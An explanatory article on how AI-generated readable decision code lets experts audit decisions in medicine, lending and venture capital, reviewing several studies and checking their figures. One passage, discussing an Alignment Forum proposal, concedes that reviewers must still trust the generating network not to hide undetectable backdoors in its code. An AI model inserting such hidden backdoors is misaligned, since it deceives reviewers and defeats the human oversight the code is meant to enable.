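# How readable code written by AI lets experts check decisions, and where that fails

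## What does it mean for an expert to check an AI-assisted decision?

Hospitals, welfare offices, banks and investors use computer models to help decide individual cases, such as whether to offer a patient a test, pay a claim or back a company's founder. Someone has to answer for each decision, and what that person can check depends on how the software reaches its result. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a case and return a verdict, but it can also write an ordinary computer program that returns the verdicts instead. People can read that program before anyone relies on it, though researchers disagree about how useful reading it is.

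### One decision, three arrangements

Suppose a clinic wants to decide which patients should have a blood test for type 2 diabetes. It has a record of each patient's age, weight, diagnoses and the date of their last test.

The clinic could train a classifier, a statistical model that learns from past patients' records and whether each patient turned out to have diabetes. The classifier gives each new patient a score, such as 0.71, and the clinic tests everyone above a cut-off. The reviewer, who checks the procedure before or during its use, sees the score. If the classifier is a large neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees, a reviewer who opens its file will find thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing to a doctor. Such a classifier is called a black-box model, meaning that a person cannot work out how it gets from input to output by inspecting it.

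The clinic could instead send each record to a language model and ask whether the patient needs the test. The model would answer yes or no, usually with a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons concern only that patient, so the reviewer learns little about the next one, even though having sentences to read makes the decision look easier to check. There is also no guarantee that the written reasons match the computation behind the answer, because the language model is itself a very large neural network and so a black box. In *ALLMTS*, a study of telephone triage, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) object that a model's free-form reasoning gives an auditor no link between the recommendation and the standards a triage service must follow.

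In the last arrangement the clinic asks the language model once, for a function in the programming language Python, and then runs the function on every record. An invented example:

```python
def flag_for_test(p):
    if p["has_diabetes"] or p["months_since_test"] < 36:
        return False
    return p["age"] >= 35 and p["bmi"] >= 25
```

Here the reviewer sees the whole procedure. The function skips patients who already have diabetes or who had a test in the past three years, and flags anyone else aged 35 or over with a body mass index of 25 or more. A doctor can immediately object that the function doesn't check for diabetes in an earlier pregnancy, which raises a woman's later risk, so it will never flag a 30-year-old with that history. A programmer would probably ask what happens to a patient who has never had a test, and whose record therefore holds no number of months since the last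 one. Python would stop with an error. The doctor is the subject expert in this example, and few people can raise both objections.

A generated program is decision code that a language model writes and that then runs without the model. A rule is one condition in that code, together with its effect on the result. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) used a generated program in venture capital. They gave GPT-5.2 a description of their data and 120 profiles of company founders, half of them successful, and asked for 30 rules in Python. One rule returns "true" for a founder who attended a university in the world's top 50 and has at least one earlier stock-market listing or company sale. The team then ran the rules on 4,500 founders with no further calls to the model. Asking a language model to check each founder against each rule would have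 taken 135,000 separate judgements.

Mahesh and colleagues also argue that an analyst can inspect a rule that gives odd results, change it and run it again, which nobody can do with a language model's verdict. That seems right, but the paper describes no trial in which investors read the rules. A reader would also need to see the weights, because a statistical formula gives each rule a weight and adds them up to produce the outcome.

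An expert can audit a decision procedure by reading its rules or by testing it, which means feeding it inputs and studying its outputs without looking inside. Testing is possible in all three arrangements, since the clinic can run a thousand old records through a classifier, a language model or a function and count the mistakes. Reading the rules makes it easier to choose which inputs to test. Someone who has seen the function above knows to try a patient aged 34 and another aged 35, but with a black box they would have to guess where the answers change.

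Owners of black-box models often add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) describe two well-known methods, SHAP and LIME, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. SHAP gives each feature of a case a number for its contribution to one prediction. For the patient with a score of 0.71, it might assign 0.2 to weight and 0.1 to age. LIME makes small changes to the case and fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for the changed cases. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) stresses that such explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to the original model.

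### Same input, same answer

A deterministic algorithm always produces the same output from a given input. The function above is deterministic because it only compares stored values with fixed thresholds. Generated code can be nondeterministic, for instance if it draws a random number, but the reader can see the line that does this.

A language model may answer the same request differently for two reasons. One is sampling. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks among them partly at random. An operator can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. The answers can still differ, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can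 affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service, changes the order in which the chips add. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks, and the text diverges from there. According to tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026), a thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

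Different wordings can express the same decision, however, and studies that count changed decisions mostly find fewer changes than the eighty wordings suggest. The highest rate comes from Janiszewski and colleagues, who had GPT-5.2 place 50 callers in one of five urgency bands, ten times each. The band changed at least once for 20% of the callers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, compared 499 pairs of identical runs of Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero and found two changed answers, each by one level. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found that models gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of questions. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 11 of 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the clinical cases, with sampling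 switched on.

So a model's inconsistency is a fairly weak reason to prefer code. In the triage study, the directly questioned model placed 12 of the 50 callers in the wrong band on all ten runs, and making it more consistent would not have helped them. A black box can also be perfectly consistent. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) used a fixed neural network to choose support measures for students and recorded no changed decisions, which the paper calls a standard property of any pure function.

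The generated program also lets a reviewer see which facts affect the decision and which do not. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) shows why this matters. It presented clinical cases to language models and physicians in an original and an altered version, and the models' performance dropped substantially even on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. A function that reads only four fields cannot react to the phrasing of a note, though a person or other software must first extract those fields from the note.

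That last step explains why many working systems combine a language model with fixed code. In Janiszewski and colleagues' system, a language model answers yes-or-no questions from a nursing guideline about the caller, and a fixed rule then takes the most urgent question with a "yes" as the decision. The urgency band changed between runs for 6% of callers, compared with 20% when the model decided alone. A reviewer can read the rule and compare each answer with the note, but can't inspect how the model reached its answers. Chejarla (2026) reports a similar split in *Anchor and Check*. A pure function compares the answers of two or three model calls, so an auditor can replay the decision from its record, although the hosted service would not reproduce the answers themselves.

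### Where the argument comes from

Researchers argued for readable decision procedures before language models could program. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, whose own structure a person can follow, rather than explanations attached to models that people cannot follow. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if a company keeps it secret.

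Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. Every post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, repeats a version of this argument by the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who adds that lawmakers could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. Rudin had already suggested much the same requirement.

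The mandate matters only if such cases are common, and Rudin says they are. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score based on more than 130 factors that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules and found one with three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Florida data resemble those of COMPAS. Readers can also see that the rules treat young men and young women differently, and can object to that.

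Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the accuracy claim mainly to tabular data in which chance plays a large part in the outcome, and grants that complicated neural networks dominate in vision and language. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that users must test the claim rather than assume it, even within those limits. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more computation and domain expertise to build, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build them. She answers that the analysts' time costs less than a flawed model.

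Language models may be able to supply some of that labour. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on keeping advanced AI safe, proposes using them to write programs that people can inspect. A reader who has checked a mathematical proof does not need to trust the mathematician, but someone who is not good at chess has to trust the player who chose a move. If a neural network writes a program that chooses the moves, people can inspect the program and trust it, even if nobody trusts the network or can verify the moves.

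The post's medical example is homeopathy. Developers can train a chatbot not to recommend it and test the chatbot on thousands of prompts, but they cannot test every prompt. An expert system is a program made of explicit medical rules, so someone reading it might be able to show that no input leads to that recommendation.

One commenter doubted that the resulting expert system would be any good, because interesting tasks have many edge cases and edge cases break expert systems. The commenter wrote that readable code would help people understand a failure after it happened, but that a set of ad hoc rules might be no more robust than a model trained for the task, and the rules could interact in unexpected ways. The commenter asked whether the author knew of a hard task where an expert system outperforms such a model.

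The author replied that the labour of building expert systems is a bigger problem than poor performance. IBM's Watson took a large team four years to build, but the author argued that many language models working together could do a thousand years' worth of programming over a weekend. The author would also accept some loss of performance in exchange for transparency, as long as the loss was not too large.

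This answers the complaint about labour better than the one about robustness. It also shifts the labour from writing rules to reading them, and a thousand years' worth of rules is a lot to read. The author also concedes that the network must at least write code without hiding backdoors that the reviewers cannot detect. The reviewers therefore still have to trust the network to some extent, and how much depends on how good they are at reviewing.

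### Four premises

Put together, the argument that generated programs let experts check decisions needs four things to be true.

1. The rules are visible. Everything that settles a case stands in the program, in a form that the reviewer can follow. A program that asks a black-box model for one of its inputs meets this only in part.
2. Visible rules can be judged. A subject expert can tell from a rule, perhaps with a few test cases, whether it is right. "Aged 35 or over" passes easily. A weight of 0.37 on a laboratory value is just as visible, and may leave a doctor with no opinion at all.
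3. Reviewers will judge them correctly. Real people, on an ordinary working day, notice the wrong threshold and the missing group of patients, and they leave the sound rules alone.
4. The effort is affordable. The review costs less than the errors it prevents, and a cheaper check would not have caught the same errors.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid gives some support to the second. Her team found that complex methods predicted manhole fires and explosions no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. The power engineers could discuss the simple models, so their comments helped the team find faults in the data and refine the problem. This account is one team's recollection, and it includes no count of what the engineers overlooked or the hours they spent.

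## Can a language model learn an accurate readable program from data?

CORELS, the algorithm that found Rudin's three rules for predicting arrests, searches data for rules without a language model. Researchers have since tested whether a language model can write rules that are as accurate, using short texts and records of company founders, hospital patients and bank customers. In these systems, the language model proposes code, ordinary software runs the code on past cases with known outcomes and counts the mistakes, and the model then revises the code or adds to it. The systems differ mainly in how much code the model writes at a time.

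### Thirty rules at once

Mahesh and colleagues used VCBench, a benchmark of 4,500 anonymised founder profiles. Each profile lists the founder's education, jobs and industry, and any earlier stock-market listings or company sales. The benchmark counts founders as successful if their company went public, was bought or raised more than $500 million, and 9% of them succeeded. GPT-5.2 writes 30 rules, then software runs them on all the founders and discards the weak rules.

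A rule has to pass filters for lift, significance and coverage. Lift is the success rate among the founders a rule matches, divided by the success rate among all founders. For example, about 27% of founders with an earlier listing or sale succeeded, compared with 9% of all founders, so a rule that matches them has a lift of 3.05. Lift must be above 1, and the rule's success rate must be one that would arise by luck less than 5% of the time. Coverage, the share of founders a rule matches, must be at least 1%, or 45 people, because a success rate among fewer people is unreliable. It must also be at most 50%, because a rule that matches most founders hardly separates them.

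In the first round, 19 of the 30 rules passed. When the team gave 50 sample profiles to GPT-5.2 instead of 120, only 30% of the rules passed the coverage filter, since most described only a few people in the sample. A logistic regression weights the surviving rules. Before the second round, the software groups founders who match similar rules and finds the groups where successes and failures look alike. GPT-5.2 is given examples from those groups and writes 30 more rules to tell the successes from the failures.

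The results use precision (P), the share of flagged founders who succeeded, and recall (R), the share of successful founders whom the method flagged. F0.5 combines the two into one number that favours precision:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 as published | F0.5 from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% | 28.0% |
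| Rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o reading each profile | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| o3 reading each profile | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that the second-round rules outperform GPT-4o. The rules do have higher precision, but GPT-4o has a slightly higher published F0.5. The published figures are also inconsistent. A precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% give an F0.5 of 29.8%, almost five points above the printed value, while the other rows match the formula to within half a point. Averaging over several test runs can cause small gaps, but one this large suggests that one of the three numbers is wrong. If the precision and the F0.5 are right, recall would be 10.7%.

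The 37.5% precision is probably too high. The team used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the weights on four fifths of the founders, tests them on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every founder has been a test case. The test is fair only if the test founders played no part in choosing the rules. But as Mahesh and colleagues describe the procedure, the filters ran on all 4,500 founders before the split, so a rule could survive because it happened to fit founders later used to test it. Such chance fits are more likely for rules that match few people. Of the five second-round rules with the highest lift, four match fewer than 1% of founders, which is the team's own minimum, and one of those rests on 17 people. Running the filters separately inside each split would show whether, and by how much, the precision is inflated.

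More capable models that read the profiles directly are more precise than the rules, at 43.2% for o3 and 59.1% for GPT-5, but they flag far fewer founders. Of the roughly 405 successes in the data, the rules find about 66 by flagging 176 founders, and o3 finds about 30 by flagging 69. GPT-5's published F0.5 of 16.1% implies a recall of about 4%, or some 17 successes among 28 flagged founders. An investor who wants a long list of candidates would prefer the rules, but one who can back only 25 companies would prefer GPT-5. The team does not report how precise the rules would be if the cut-off on their score were raised to produce a short list.

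### Correcting a whole program

A language model can also write a complete program and then repair it. *Iterative Learning of Computable Phenotypes for Treatment Resistant Hypertension* (Aldeia, Herman and La Cava, 2025) tests this on a primary care problem, apparent treatment-resistant hypertension, which is blood pressure that stays high on three classes of drug or takes four to treat. Guidelines recommend testing these patients for primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder that doctors diagnose in fewer than 10% of the people who have it. To look for patients to test, a hospital can use a computable phenotype, a program that finds patients with a given condition in electronic health records. Specialists often write these programs by hand and have to adapt them for each hospital.

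The loop is named after its steps, which are synthesize, execute, debug and instruct. GPT-4o writes a Python function that returns a probability for each patient, and software runs the function on the training patients. If Python stops with an error, the software sends GPT-4o the error message. If the function runs, the software prompts GPT-4o for a better version, giving it the function's error rates, up to ten patients the function wrongly flagged and up to ten it missed. After ten rounds, the software keeps the version that did best on the training data.

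GPT-4o therefore receives at most 200 example patients, but the software scores every version of the program on all the training patients and uses those scores to choose the final one. A physician still had to review the charts of several hundred people, so the method does not reduce the need for expert labels as much as Aldeia and colleagues suggest.

The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, the software ranks patients by their probability and moves a cut-off down the ranking. Each cut-off gives one precision and one recall, and these points form the curve. The area is 1 if every true case ranks above every other patient. For a random ranking, it roughly equals the share of true cases, which was 0.24 among the 300 patients held back for the final test.

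The loop helped most when the prompt was poor. With only the name of the condition and the full list of more than 300 data fields, GPT-4o's first attempt scored 0.61 and its program after the loop scored 0.86. When the prompt also defined the condition and listed only the relevant fields, the scores were 0.71 and 0.79. Aldeia and colleagues then ran an optimiser that adjusted the constants in each program. This raised the 0.79 to 0.85, the result they emphasise, but lowered the 0.86 to 0.74. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.90. The gap of 0.05 is uncertain because the test had only about 72 true cases and the 90% confidence intervals overlap (0.78 to 0.91 for the tuned program and 0.84 to 0.94 for the forest). The tuned program was also the best of 50 runs. On average over those runs, the statistical methods other than the single decision tree beat the language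 models.

The tuned program has 59 nodes and the forest has 5,539. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a node in a program is a piece of syntax and a node in a forest is a branching point or end point of a tree, but the forest is too large for anyone to read. FEAT, an older method that searches for compact formulas, also produced a short model, with a size of 44 and an AUPRC of 0.80. The language model's main advantage over FEAT is that it can start from a description in plain English.

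Without the loop, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini occasionally wrote worthless functions that gave each data field a random weight, or that tried to train a classifier on labels they did not have. A function with random weights still runs without an error and returns numbers that look like probabilities. Worthless functions became much rarer once the software scored each version on patients with known diagnoses. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures probably understate what current models can do.

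Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, give the language model more information before it writes a program. A statistical probe computes each data field's distribution in the training data and how strongly the field is associated with the outcome. A medical knowledge probe prompts the model to give, for each field, the likely direction of that association, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and a confidence level. The model then writes a first program from the results of both probes.

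In each later round, the software gives the model a sample of the training patients its program still gets wrong. It also gives the model patients whom the previous version got right but the latest gets wrong, to show what the last edit broke. The model may make only small changes to thresholds, weights or conditions, and must explain them in writing. The software keeps every version that runs, even if it is worse than the one before, and at the end picks the one that did best on a separate validation set. In one example from critical care, the first version flagged about 95% of the patients with the outcome but correctly ruled out only 15% of the others. The software chose the tenth version, which balanced the two better.

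With 1,000 training patients from the critical-care data, programs written without either probe were right for 55.8% of the test patients. The knowledge probe alone raised this to 59.4%, the statistical probe alone to 70.7%, and both together to 70.8%. With ten training patients, each probe alone gave 57% to 58%, and both together gave 64.1%. Medical knowledge seems to help mainly when there are too few patients for reliable statistics.

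Xu and colleagues report their best results for small samples, where the choice of measure affects how the methods rank. They use F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. Half of their test patients have the outcome, so a program that flags everybody is right half the time but has an F1 of 0.667. On data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the task was to detect depression from blood measurements. With ten training patients, the generated programs had an F1 of 0.623, the highest of any method that did not simply flag everyone, but they were right only 53.3% of the time. Logistic regression had a lower F1 but was right 55.5% of the time, and neither method is accurate enough to be useful to a doctor.

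The critical-care result is better evidence. With ten training patients, the generated programs were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best of ten other methods. With 50 patients, three of the other methods were more accurate than the programs, though one of them only barely. The study also used a validation set of another 1,000 patients with known outcomes to choose which version of the program to use, so a hospital with only ten labelled patients could not repeat this result.

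The gap between the generated programs and LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, was largest when the outcome was rare. Xu and colleagues trained both on 1,000 critical-care patients, about one in fifty of whom had the outcome. Over three runs, the generated programs found 1,140 of the 1,500 test patients who had it and wrongly flagged 616 of the 1,500 who did not. LightGBM found eight. But the team had LightGBM flag only patients with a probability above 0.5 and did not correct for the rarity of the outcome. An analyst would normally lower the cut-off or give the rare cases more weight. The language model, by contrast, had instructions to avoid programs that give almost everyone the same answer, and half the patients in the validation set used to choose the final program had the outcome. The advantage also did not hold on the UK Biobank data, where, with 3,000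 training patients and the same imbalance, the generated programs flagged nearly everybody.

### One rule at a time

*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes CLIPPER, a system that prompts a language model for one rule at a time and uses an older algorithm to determine what to do with each rule. The algorithm comes from SLIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999. It is a form of boosting, which gives every training case a weight and raises the weights of the cases that the rules so far get wrong, so that the next rule focuses on them.

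In each round the software draws up to 100 training cases, favouring those with high weights, and shows them to the language model. The model returns a Python function that is true for some cases, which the rule then "covers". The software runs the function on the whole training set and adds up the weights of the positive cases it covers (p) and of the negative cases it covers (q). The rule's own weight is

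α = ½ ln((p + ε) / (q + ε)), where ε = 1/(2n)

n is the number of training cases, and ε only prevents division by zero. The software then multiplies the weight of each covered positive case by e^(−α) and the weight of each covered negative case by e^α, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose that 24% of the training cases are positive. The program starts from a default score of ½ ln(0.24/0.76) = −0.58, so it answers "negative" unless rules raise the score above zero. A first reweighting then gives the positive and the negative cases half of the total weight each. The model writes a rule that covers positive cases with a total weight of p = 0.30 and negative cases with a total weight of q = 0.10. The rule adds ½ ln 3, or 0.55, to the score of each case it covers. The software keeps the rule because √p − √q is 0.23, compared with 0 for another adjustment of the default. It then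 reweights the covered cases, which lowers the weight of the positive ones from 0.30 to 0.17 and raises that of the negative ones from 0.10 to 0.17. With these new weights, the rule is no better than chance on the cases it covers, so the next rule has to capture a different pattern.

To decide a new case, the program adds the default score to the weights of the rules that cover the case, and labels the case "positive" if the total is above zero. With the default at −0.58, a case covered only by the rule above scores −0.03 and is labeled negative. Rules that do not cover the case have no effect, so a reviewer can explain a decision by listing the few rules that do.

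Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on eight public datasets that other researchers had picked as suitable for readable models, including the COMPAS records. Their default language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap one. The table gives the average share of wrong predictions on the seven larger datasets. In both CLIPPER rows, the language model could use the software to count the cases a draft rule would cover.

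| Training cases | 100 | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER, one rule per request | 24.8% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| Same model, whole program in one request | 25.4% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| SLIPPER, no language model | 26.2% | 23.9% | 22.4% | 22.0% | 21.3% |

The language model helps when data are scarce, but the old search algorithm overtakes it somewhere between 250 and 600 cases. CLIPPER does better when its prompt also lists the most useful single condition for each column, which SLIPPER's search supplies. With that list and 1,200 cases, CLIPPER's error falls to 21.7%, compared with 23.0% for CORELS, but with 2,000 cases SLIPPER still has a lower error. Two other established methods do about as well. With 1,200 cases, RuleFit, which combines rules with a weighted formula, has an error of 21.8%, and a sum of 15 one-question decision trees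 has an error of 21.7%. For ordinary tables of data, a language model can write rules about as good as those that existing software finds.

The table also shows that the procedure matters. Asking for the whole program at once gives results that do not improve with more data. Changing the language model makes less difference. With 250 training cases, the errors of six models differed by at most 1.5 points, and Flash-Lite nearly matched the best model at a cost of about four cents per program.

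The programs are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of data. The more accurate programs are somewhat longer. With 2,000 cases, the version with the extra hints averages 16 rules, while plain SLIPPER averages about 9. Kumar and colleagues also caution that one Python rule can contain several operations, so the number of rules is a poor measure of how much effort a program takes to read.

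Part of the language model's contribution is its prior knowledge of the world. To measure this, the team replaced the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with meaningless identifiers, so nothing indicated which numbers were ages or incomes. With 250 training cases, the average error over all eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. SLIPPER, which doesn't use names, had an error of 23.1%, so the language model lost its advantage and fell slightly behind. Some of the increase may also reflect memorisation, because the model's training data probably included online discussions of these well-known datasets, and hiding the names would make them harder to recognise.

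### Rules for text

Classical rule learners are weak on text because they can usually only check whether a particular word occurs. A language model can write regular expressions, which are patterns that match many spellings and phrasings, and it knows which words mean similar things. On five collections of spam messages and customer reviews, with 750 training texts each, Kumar and colleagues report an average error of 14.8% for CLIPPER, 26.0% for SLIPPER and 21.3% for the best other readable method. The model may have seen those collections in training, so the team added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. CLIPPER's lead over SLIPPER was much smaller on that set, with an error of 6.9% against 8.4%.

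The way the software handles the language model's rules also affects accuracy on text. RuleChef (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) also has a language model write rules from labelled examples, but the model starts with a small set and then revises it to fix mistakes. Kumar and colleagues ran both systems with the same model to sort customer questions to a bank into five categories. CLIPPER had the lower error in all 50 runs, by about 28 to 30 percentage points on average. With 200 training questions, its error was 8.0%, compared with 39.7% for RuleChef. During its revisions, RuleChef tended to replace its first rules with one broad pattern per category, and the resulting rules matched only about half of the test questions. CLIPPER's developers ran this comparison themselves, using RuleChef's own script and settings. However, they used a small model, and RuleChef may depend more on a strong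 one.

CLIPPER can also write rules that extract values from text, which is relevant to the earlier objection that someone has to turn a doctor's note into data fields before a readable program can use it. One rule looks for a number followed by "-year-old" and returns the age. Another finds a platelet count given in thousands and multiplies it by 1,000. On 1,120 values in patient notes, such as weight, sodium and heart rate, 96.1% of the values the Python rules returned were correct, and the rules found 91.4% of the values they should have. Rules the team wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a far more capable model, did only slightly better, at 97.0% and 93.7%. So for simple quantities like these, a reviewer could read the extraction step as well as the decision.

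Judging what a note is about is much harder. In another test, the program had to choose which of 55 medical calculators fit a patient's note. After training on more than 3,000 notes, CLIPPER chose correctly 28.5% of the time and SLIPPER 30.9%. Both did better than guessing, which would be right about 2% of the time, but neither was accurate enough for a clinic to use.

### What readability costs in accuracy

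Xu and colleagues tested black-box models, older readable methods and generated programs on the same patients, which makes theirs the most useful comparison for structured records with plenty of training data. One of the older methods, the explainable boosting machine, learns a curve for each data field and adds up the values from the curves, so a reviewer can read it as a set of graphs. The table gives each method's share of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

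| Method | Depression, 3,000 training patients | Critical care, 1,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best black box | 68.8% | 76.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 65.2% | 76.5% |
| CORELS rule list | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Generated program | 56.1% | 70.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe their programs as comparable to the strongest methods, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of almost 13 points on depression and 6 on critical care. The explainable boosting machine, which is also readable, loses 3.6 and 0.4 points. Readability itself therefore reduced accuracy fairly little on these data, much as Rudin argues, and most of the loss came from the way the language model built its program. On the depression data, the generated programs were less accurate with 3,000 training patients than with 1,000, while LightGBM improved by more than five points. The language model probably cannot make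 use of the extra patients because it is given only a few mistakes per round and makes small edits. CLIPPER's method of scoring each rule on all the data might lose less accuracy, but Kumar and colleagues compare it mainly with other readable methods, so the gap between it and a black-box model is unknown.

With very few cases, a readable program can be as accurate as a black box, as it was for ten critical-care patients, because the black box has too little data to learn from. On text, the difference in accuracy depends on the task. CLIPPER's rules misclassify only 2% of text messages when sorting spam from non-spam, so a black box could do only slightly better. On film reviews, the rules get a quarter of the labels wrong, and a current language model that reads the review directly would almost certainly do better.

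Images and chess positions are the hardest inputs for short rules, because a single pixel or square carries almost no information. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025), a language model writes features, which are functions that turn an input into one number. For chess, a feature might add up the value of each side's pieces and return the difference. Decision trees then learn thresholds on these numbers. One version of the method, D-ID3, finds the branch of the tree with the most errors and prompts the model for new features that would separate the cases there. The prompt includes the questions that lead to that branch and, if the input can be written as text, some of the cases.

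Poesia and Sampaio report that these models are often competitive with neural networks in accuracy on chess positions, small images and the detection of AI-written text. However, a single chess model can use up to 50,000 lines of generated code. A person can read any one of its functions, but reading them all at a line per second would take about 14 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the trees combine them.

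## Can a language model turn written guidelines into correct code?

Hospitals, tax offices and benefits agencies often don't need to learn rules from past cases, because a guideline, form or law already states them. The language model then only has to translate that text into code, and a reviewer can compare the code with the text. Suppose the clinic's guideline recommends the diabetes test for overweight adults aged 35 to 70. A doctor who compares the guideline with the clinic's function can see that the function has no upper age limit. A rule learned from data has no such source text, so the reviewer can only check whether the rule is plausible and predicts well.

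Written guidelines can be hard to translate into code because they may leave out a detail that the code needs or have two meanings. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which concerns legislation, calls writing the rules the bottleneck, since running code exactly is of little use if its rules are wrong.

Current models can turn a single sentence of policy into correct code with little trouble. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one sentence five times. Three drafts passed all six hidden test cases on the first attempt, and the other two passed after the model fixed a syntax error. Real guidelines and tax forms are much longer, and their rules depend on one another.

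### Lung cancer guidelines

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn clinical guidelines into "rule packs". A rule pack lists the facts that a guideline uses and the values each fact can take. It also contains formulas for working out other facts from these, such as the stage of a cancer, and a decision graph, which is a series of questions whose answers lead to a treatment scenario.

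After the models wrote the code, the team audited its structure, tested it on examples based on the guidelines, and reviewed and revised it by hand. They froze it before the evaluation. They do not report how many errors each check found, so the study does not show how good the first drafts were. They also caution that their checks do not replace independent clinical validation.

For lung cancer, the graph chooses among nine scenarios from American and Chinese guidelines. Rewritten in Python, the published list of checks looks roughly like this:

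```python
def scenario(p):
    if p["M"] == 1:
        if p["driver"] and p["progressed_after_therapy"]:
            return "advanced, driver mutation, later treatment"
        if p["driver"]:
            return "advanced, driver mutation, first treatment"
        if p["few_metastases"] and p["lesions"] <= 5 and p["first_treatment"]:
            return "few metastases"
        if p["progressed_after_therapy"]:
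            return "advanced, no driver mutation, later treatment"
        return "advanced, no driver mutation, first treatment"
    if p["tumour_removed"]:
        return "treatment after surgery"
    if p["N"] == 3:
        return "locally advanced, surgery not possible"
    if p["N"] == 2 or p["T"] >= 3:
        return "surgery may be possible"
    return "surgery possible"
```

T describes the tumour's size and reach, N the affected lymph nodes, and M whether the cancer has spread to distant parts of the body. A driver mutation is a genetic change that helps the tumour grow and that a drug may be able to target. One patient in the study had a 1.8 cm tumour, one affected lymph node and no distant spread, and surgeons had already removed the tumour. For this patient, the graph skips the first block, stops at "treatment after surgery", and passes that part of the guideline to a language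 model, which writes the treatment plan.

A cancer specialist could check this function against the guideline in a few minutes, and might object to its defaults. The function would assign a patient with distant spread whose tumour hasn't been tested for mutations to "no driver mutation". The model that writes the plan does receive the information that the mutation status is unknown, but only after the rules have chosen the scenario.

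Lu and colleagues compared the code with a model's own reasoning by giving both the same patient data and the correct cancer stage. They measured how often each chose the scenario that matched the clinician's actual plan.

| Who chooses the scenario | All patients | Patients with distant spread |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a list of the scenarios | 38.3% | 4.9% |
| Model with the guideline's entry rules as well | 59.5% | 49.1% |
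| The same, reasoning step by step | 58.3% | 52.1% |
| Code | 79.9% | 86.8% |

The 20% of cases where the code disagrees are not all coding errors. A clinician may have had good reason to depart from the guideline. A keyword program also assigned each plan to a scenario, and it can assign the wrong one.

On a separate collection of 7,458 cases from 440 guidelines, the system with code scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement with the correct conclusion, while the best method that leaves the decision to the model scored 83.7. The lead was less than half a point on another collection, a multiple-choice test, because the rules often left several options open and the model had to pick one.

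All these comparisons are between code written by two of the strongest available models and the reasoning of models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A frontier model would probably follow nine ordered rules much more reliably. The study is good evidence that frontier models, with human correction, can write usable guideline code, but weaker evidence that the code would beat those same models applying the guideline themselves.

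### Definitions of diseases in health records

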